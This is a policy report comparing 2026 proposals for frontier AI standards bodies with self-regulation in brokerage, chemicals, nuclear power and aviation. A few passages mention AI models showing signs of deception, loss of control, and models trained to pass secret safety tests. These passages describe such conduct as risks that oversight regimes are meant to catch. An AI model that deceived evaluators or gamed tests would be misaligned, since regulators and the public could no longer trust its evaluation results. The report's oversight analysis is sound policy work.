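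### How brokers regulate themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

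Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving. FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually after consulting committees that include brokers, and its board approves the draft. The SEC then publishes it for comment and accepts or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own.

FINRA has the range of penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It can warn, fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion ends the firm's business with the public. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million over outages and misleading information. A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

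The clearest failure of this system came under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Share prices in the early 1990s moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the academics William Christie and Paul Schultz used price data to show that dealers in many large companies' shares almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5, and the dealers earned the difference. In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to police them. The SEC made it give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

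Later evidence is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost them found work in the industry within a year. That suggests weak discipline, though it doesn't show that direct government regulation would have done better. The study was possible because brokers' disciplinary records are public.

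FINRA's power to expel firms is also legally uncertain. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise. A private AI body that blocked a model by itself would face the same objection, so an agency would probably have to confirm the decision before it took effect.

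### Google's two versions

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and at the time chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to compete for scientists and buy a lot of computing power.

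The body would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores rather than by the ageing compute thresholds in American and European law. It would write tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and run them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Developers would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months.

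Developers would start by voluntarily submitting models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States, wherever it was developed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis gives no date for making the tests compulsory and doesn't say who would decide that they were ready. Developers that preferred voluntary testing could try to delay the change by calling for more validation.

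A month earlier, Google had published a more cautious plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, whose board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it and have the final veto. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Any company that had built a frontier model would become a member. The test for membership would be training computation above 10²⁶ FLOP until the FARO or NIST had a better test based on capabilities.

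Until technical standards exist, members would hire established audit firms for annual "procedural" audits, which check whether a company followed its own published safety framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would also attest that it had followed the framework. A company with a vague framework would pass easily, which is also a weakness of California's SB 53. Google also wants auditors to work from a predefined set of documents, companies to be able to fix problems before an audit report is final, and the reports to go to the FARO confidentially.

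It isn't clear how binding the plan would be. Google modeled the FARO on bodies that "write and enforce binding rules", but the company's president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" in Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Pielemeier and colleagues read the plan as a system of self-certification in which the government would have no discretionary power to block a release.

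### Amodei's agency and Altman's international forum

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified outsiders to test frontier models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner. A public agency would make the final decision and could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an unsafe aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

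Amodei asked for more on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside each company to check its precautions. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, but only through a defined process, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

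The remaining two principles concern speed. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. A company might have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The other would moderate the pace of the whole industry. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei no longer favours doing this by capping the computation used for research, and would instead block models that reach a given capability without matching safety and security. Parekh thinks that this, together with the power to block training, would come close to a licence to train.

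Anthropic has started its own version of the wait, which lasts 14 days per model and could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a set of prepared tests, but not for work like AISI's on OpenAI's biological safeguards. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. These are among the few known cases of a developer voluntarily accepting a delay. Amodei still argues that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

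OpenAI's position is less clear. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Sam Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. That threat would work on a country with no good alternative to American models, but it weakens as Chinese models such as Kimi K3 catch up. Within the US, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body but doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

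On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that OpenAI, unlike Amodei, names no government role or means of enforcement.

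| Plan | Who sets standards | Who tests or audits | Compulsory? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July 2026 | New industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | Not at first | Nobody at first; later, models would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Google, June 2026 | FARO, subject to an agency's veto | Audit firms that developers hire | Membership yes; audits unclear | No explicit power |
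| Altman, mid-2026 | International forum under US leadership | Independent outsiders | In effect, for those who want access to models and markets | The forum, by limiting access |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Law and a public agency | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Yes | The government, which could also stop training |
| September talks | A self-regulatory body | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

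The last row covers OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google about Hassabis's proposal, which OpenAI disclosed on September 15. There was no consensus on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, all three companies signed the White House accord, which lets each signatory hire its own auditor.

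A voluntary body could open without an act of Congress, which is a large practical advantage. The powers Amodei wants would need a statute. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect a presidential veto.

### Who benefits from the rules

All of these plans come from companies that would have to follow them. University of Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic reason for suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture.

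The argument depends on who has enough at stake to organise. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and moves that money to five companies. Each company gains $100 million a year, so it will pay for lawyers and lobbyists to defend the rule, while no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5. Politicians therefore hear mainly from the companies. Stigler listed favours an industry may seek, including subsidies, help in fixing prices, and limits on new competitors.

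The main worry in AI is that a standards body would limit new competitors. If certification costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $100 million pays 20 percent. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* makes the same point about lawyers, security teams and connections in Washington, which the three largest developers already have. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing. But a challenger would have to pay the full cost just as it became good enough to compete with the leaders.

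People with very different aims accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the accusation to argue against binding rules, claiming that Anthropic was spreading fear to win regulation that would damage start-ups. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His November proposals would restrict Anthropic at least as much as anyone else, since they cover its training runs and its internal use of models.

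That is only a partial answer, because a slowdown can help the leading company. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

Smaller developers make the same accusation about rules that large companies negotiate in private. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but wants to know who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere's framework scored lowest in SaferAI's grading, which gives the company a reason to resist strict standards but doesn't invalidate his questions.

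The talks over the secret federal framework gave smaller companies a concrete grievance, because only a handful of companies took part, according to a source in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obligations. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Since an exemption can hurt exempt companies in this way, a standards body would need to let them apply for certification.

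Public-interest critics worry about what company-written rules leave out. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) makes this complaint about Google's plan, which assigns national-security dangers to the FARO and leaves jobs, privacy and children's safety to existing law or separate policies. A board of engineers and executives would be unlikely to change that division. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that give a voice to civil society and to the people AI affects. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is necessary and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

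But Stigler's theory is a poor argument for having no rules. A few large companies can influence a private meeting at the White House more easily than a rule that an agency must publish for comment. Government testers can also be influenced, hence the fears about moving CAISI's staff closer to the president. The main test of a body's design is how hard it is for companies to bend the rules and how likely outsiders are to notice.

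### Safeguards against capture

The most common safeguard is to give outsiders seats on the board. The proposals from Hassabis and Google both include independent board members, but neither promises them a majority or reserves a seat for consumers or civil society. The Nasdaq scandal suggests that the number of independent members matters. An industry majority can outvote them on questions where its members share an interest, such as how much a delay should cost them.

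Publication matters just as much, because outsiders can't expose a lenient regulator without evidence. Google's confidential audit reports would prevent outsiders from scrutinizing AI as Christie and Schultz scrutinized share dealing. Google has a fair reason for secrecy, since a report on a weak safeguard could help an attacker. But a public summary could omit such details and still show whether each company passed and how long it took to fix each problem.

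The best evidence concerns who picks the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

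Anthropic has proposed random assignment of assessors for AI, as Pielemeier and colleagues note. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the standards body could draw an auditor by lot from an approved list. An auditor who wrote a harsh report would then have no reason to fear losing the client. Google's plan and the White House accord both let the company choose its auditor. But judging a model's safeguards takes more interpretation than measuring the pollution from a chimney, as Gujarat's auditors did, where a second engineer could check the number. A lottery would also achieve little if only three firms could do the work and all of them wanted other business from the same developers.

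### The antitrust obstacle

Gomez's word "cartel" also raises an antitrust question. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts look hardest at agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models for two months, they would be limiting output, even if their only motive was safety.

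Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had justified by arguing that cheap work could lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors could not excuse a restraint on competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

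Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists testing each other's models, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety research, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic had already evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information. A joint pause is the riskiest of these. Sharing incident reports could also be risky if they revealed when a rival planned to release its next model.

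Felstead mainly worries that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation for fear of an investigation. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 to clarify what the law allowed. That December, federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies now have less official advice.

Government supervision can remove much of this risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to stockbrokers' fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A statute could do the same for an AI standards body by letting an agency approve each safety rule, including any shared waiting period. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan would lack this protection unless Congress provided it, so coordinating a slowdown would carry the most legal risk during that stage. Anthropic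 avoids the problem by waiting 14 days alone, but its rivals can carry on during that time.

The stockbrokers' case also shows the danger of exemptions. Fixed commissions protected brokers from price competition for well over a century, until the SEC and Congress ended them that same year. An exemption for AI developers would be safer if it covered testing, incident reports and pauses that an agency had approved in public, expired unless Congress renewed it, and left agreements on prices and customers illegal.

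## What aviation, nuclear power and chemicals show

The White House accord is two months old, and the standards body Hassabis proposed does not exist yet. But chemical makers, nuclear utilities and aircraft builders have decades of experience with self-policing, partnership and binding rules, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join.

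Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks work in much the same way, since each company sets its own targets.

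King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the government every year, so the researchers could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

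Members started out dirtier than average. In one statistical model, they improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than other companies.

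Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. A firm might join because it already plans to clean up, or because it has a bad record to hide. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by using the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. If local pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Plants like that one better show what membership itself does.

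Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals three to four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that cleaner processes developed in one state don't spread to plants in another. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect. But none of these analyses found that members cut pollution more than similar non-members.

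Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, because the larger one implies that members' plants would otherwise have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times non-members' actual rate, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The larger estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard.

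The slides give a plausible reason why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant, exposes the company to lawsuits and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often prevent one by being more careful. Reducing pollution takes expensive equipment, and the law left several of the toxic chemicals unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them. AI developers have behaved similarly so far. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day because they threatened its own product. Anthropic gave up its safety guarantee when keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors.

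### Adding outside certification

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to the early criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, all members needed outside certification.

This made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.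 Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and some companies may have made improvements before the deadline.

Even so, the results are a reason not to expect too much from the White House accord's external auditors. One likely explanation is that the certifiers were checking a company's management system, and a company can have good procedures for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. The auditors in Gujarat, whose random assignment did lead factories to pollute less, measured what came out of the chimney. Confirming that an AI company's safety committee meets every month is the kind of check the certifiers made, and an auditor who tries to break the safeguards is doing something closer to what the Gujarat auditors did.

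### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals' engineers

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The public reaction stopped the American nuclear industry, including utilities that had done nothing wrong, from expanding for more than three decades. By December 1979 the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The fullest history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the fact that any one utility could ruin the rest.

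In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were engineers from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more weeks writing and discussing the report. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists because INPO didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

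Once a year INPO's president met the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others there. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Top grades also lowered a site's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which the utilities insured their plants. The insurer's board would probably have considered ending the cover of any utility that left INPO.

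INPO also avoided the government's hiring problem. Utilities funded it according to how many reactors they owned, and it matched industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times CAISI's reported allocation in 2026.

People disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited the chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews, not federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's Cook nuclear plant, but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. King and Lenox report that Rees thought it mattered that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, was the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

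The best-known case supports Rees, because peer pressure removed a plant's managers only after a public regulator had closed the plant. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

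INPO's overall effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. The Deepwater Horizon commission lists large improvements since the 1980s, including far fewer emergency shutdowns. But every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists also questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry could be impartial. Outsiders couldn't easily judge, because INPO showed its assessments only to utility chief executives and site managers, although it told the NRC about serious problems. By the four tests in this report, INPO did well on information and probably on compliance, but poorly on accountability.

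### Aviation: why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such near misses. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which understood aviation but had no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot for more details. They then remove the pilot's name from the report and send back a slip proving the pilot filed it.

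The slip is valuable because pilots who report get limited immunity. The FAA doesn't use the reports against the people who file them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of the same mistake another way, it normally waives the fine or suspension, as long as the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has no recent violations. This immunity gives pilots a reason to report, and they have reason to trust it because an organization other than the FAA receives the reports. Deliberate violations remain punishable, and airlines must still report accidents to the government, so the scheme supplements formal regulation.

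Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because an increase in reports may reflect more danger or more candour. A similar scheme for AI would also protect the anonymity of individual engineers better than that of companies. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an agent filing visa applications would identify the company even without its name. A separate recipient for reports would still be useful, because AISI's testers could go on working with developers without collecting evidence against them.

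### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve technical work on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission called this "a good example" of industry and government sharing experts. By then Boeing had gained more control, because since 2009 it had been choosing and managing these employees itself, under the FAA's supervision.

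Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. In Boeing's own simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had passed it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

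The case is a warning about partnership, because the people checking the aircraft depended on Boeing for their careers while the company was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. It is also a warning about regulation, because the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft or grounded it at any time before the second crash. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed within months.

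Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The US Navy goes further in its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which it created after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. By the time of the commission's report, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

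The outside evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside AI companies would need similar protection. Employee-like access would let them see the equivalent of Boeing's simulator test, but they would also need to be employed by someone other than the developer and have a way to report what they saw without going through the developer's managers.

### The same companies under different regulators

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies act on their promises. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had publicly committed to police themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying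 the law. The paper concludes that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The findings about threats and surveillance probably differ because routine inspection makes it hard to fake compliance, whereas a threat aimed at one company encourages it to promise whatever will end the threat. The facilities that regulators threatened may also have been worse run in ways the data didn't capture. The American review of AI models in 2026 had the less promising combination, since CAISI's budget allowed little inspection and developers that stayed out risked export controls.

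Electric utilities offer a rough comparison, because the companies that accepted INPO's inspections of their nuclear plants also burned coal, which leaves toxic ash. When political opposition blocked regulation of the ash, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back and utilities relied on a voluntary action plan. In 2008 a dam holding ash failed in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants under INPO and the NRC. An ash spill is less frightening than a meltdown, so the hazard itself may explain part of the difference. But belonging to a respected self-policing scheme for one risk evidently didn't make utilities careful about another.

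In offshore drilling, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters from 2004 to 2009, although many of the same companies operated in both. After a rig explosion in 1988, Britain began requiring operators to show that they had identified their hazards and could control them. American officials wanted a similar requirement, but the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group, resisted it for years. Differences in weather, equipment and workforce could explain some of the gap in death rates, but probably not all of it.

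The commission therefore wanted any self-policing body for drilling to be separate from API. Industry representatives had told it that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", and the government had copied many of those standards into its own rules. API still announced that it was creating a safety programme, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog. An AI standards body would face the same conflict of interest if the people who set its tests also lobbied Congress for its members.

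### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, says effective programmes have three things in common. They have outside pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and they give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. The nuclear power industry had other advantages that the chemical industry lacked.

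| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals before 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator able to stop dangerous activity | Yes, the NRC | Only where a law applied | In the EU, for models on the market; in the US, export controls |
| Inspection inside the company | Every two years | Not required | Tests of models, but little inspection of companies |
| One firm's accident harms the others | Strongly | Yes, through reputation | Partly |
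| Few firms | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 members | A handful |
| Little competition between firms | Yes | No | No |
| Poor results cost money | Higher premiums | Rarely | Rarely |

The clearest advantage is that there are few developers. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the utilities' chief executives did, and would find it hard to hide a bad grade from one another. Developers have also begun to inspect each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot.

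It is less certain that AI developers would share the losses from one another's accidents. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm has a reason to care about the others' conduct but is also tempted to leave the work to them. AI developers faced something like this shared loss in 2026, when the White House told every company to report incidents after Anthropic's disclosures, and the European Commission sent questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer alarmed by one developer can switch to another the same day, so a rival may gain from an accident. Nuclear utilities mostly sold power in their own territories, so they could lend engineers to a struggling plant without losing business.

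King and Lenox add that a shared reputation is a weaker motive than a shared danger. Overfishing reduces every fisherman's catch, whatever the public thinks. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly when the public noticed it, so their association could protect them by either reducing pollution or improving public opinion. AI developers are in the same position with problems that outsiders can't easily see, such as near misses in internal testing.

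Self-policing also works badly if the least careful companies can stay out. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on forcing a minority of free-riders to comply. The NRC could force nuclear operators to comply because no one could run a reactor without its licence. No American agency has that power over AI developers, and neither the US nor the EU can easily enforce rules against a foreign company that lets anyone download its model.

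### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear inspectors examined reactors that changed fairly little. The commission pointed out that American reactors stood at fixed sites and used a small number of known designs. It doubted that INPO's methods would transfer unchanged even to oil drilling, where locations and equipment vary more. Frontier models change far faster than reactors. If a developer releases a major model every six months, an inspection every two years would miss most of them. Inspectors could still assess things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a test, how securely the company isolates its experiments and whether staff feel able to report problems.

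The older industries also had accidents to count. The chemical accident study used 23,780 yearly plant records containing 304 accidents, and still produced only a weakly significant result. Frontier AI has no comparable record. If developers released ten major models a year for five years, and each model had a 5.8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no catastrophe at all, since 0.942⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore not rule out a risk that high, even if later models were no more dangerous than earlier ones. Evidence about near misses therefore matters more in AI, and companies control most of it.

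The nuclear case is still relevant despite both differences. Commercial reactors were a young technology in 1979, with few serious accidents to learn from, and Rees describes the utilities before Three Mile Island as isolated from one another. They organised within months once they had a strong enough reason. INPO took longer to build authority, and was about eight years old when the Peach Bottom executives lost their jobs. It also had help from the NRC, which was already licensing and inspecting every plant when INPO opened. An American AI body would lack that help at first.

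## Security, the economy and consumer protection compared

Responsible Care seems to have prevented some chemical accidents without reducing pollution, so an arrangement that prevents one kind of harm may not prevent another. Google's plan for AI is already based on this idea. Walker would send only frontier models to the new industry body and update existing laws for the rest.

Partnership is most useful where there are few firms and officials hold knowledge they can't publish. Rules are more useful where there are many firms, the facts can be public and the people at risk have no part in talks between firms and government.

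| | National security | The economy | Consumer and public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A handful of developers | Hundreds of utilities and data-centre operators, millions of employers | Thousands of businesses that build AI into products |
| Who has the key knowledge | Developers know the models; officials know weapons and adversaries | Utilities, employers and government statisticians | Companies, and professionals such as doctors |
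| Need for secrecy | High | Low, apart from commercial terms | Low, apart from personal records |
| Who gets hurt | Anyone, including people abroad | People who pay bills or lose work | Users and bystanders |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often not | Often, with money | Not an injury, but officials can stop a product before it hurts many more people |

These areas overlap because one model can help a hacker, replace a clerk and advise a patient. The Hugging Face attack was a cybersecurity incident, but California is suing OpenAI over it under public nuisance law.

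### National security and the government as customer

To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials have to compare its answers with information that nobody should publish. They can also meet every frontier developer in person. Both facts favour the kind of joint testing that CAISI and AISI do.

The government also buys frontier AI models, so an agency may go easy on a supplier whose next model it needs, or be harsh on one it has fallen out with, as the Pentagon had with Anthropic.

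When intelligence agencies discover a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The US government makes this choice through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials who test frontier models will face the same choice whenever a model finds a flaw that also exists in foreign systems. The public would usually be safer if the maker fixed the flaw, but the agency may prefer to keep it secret.

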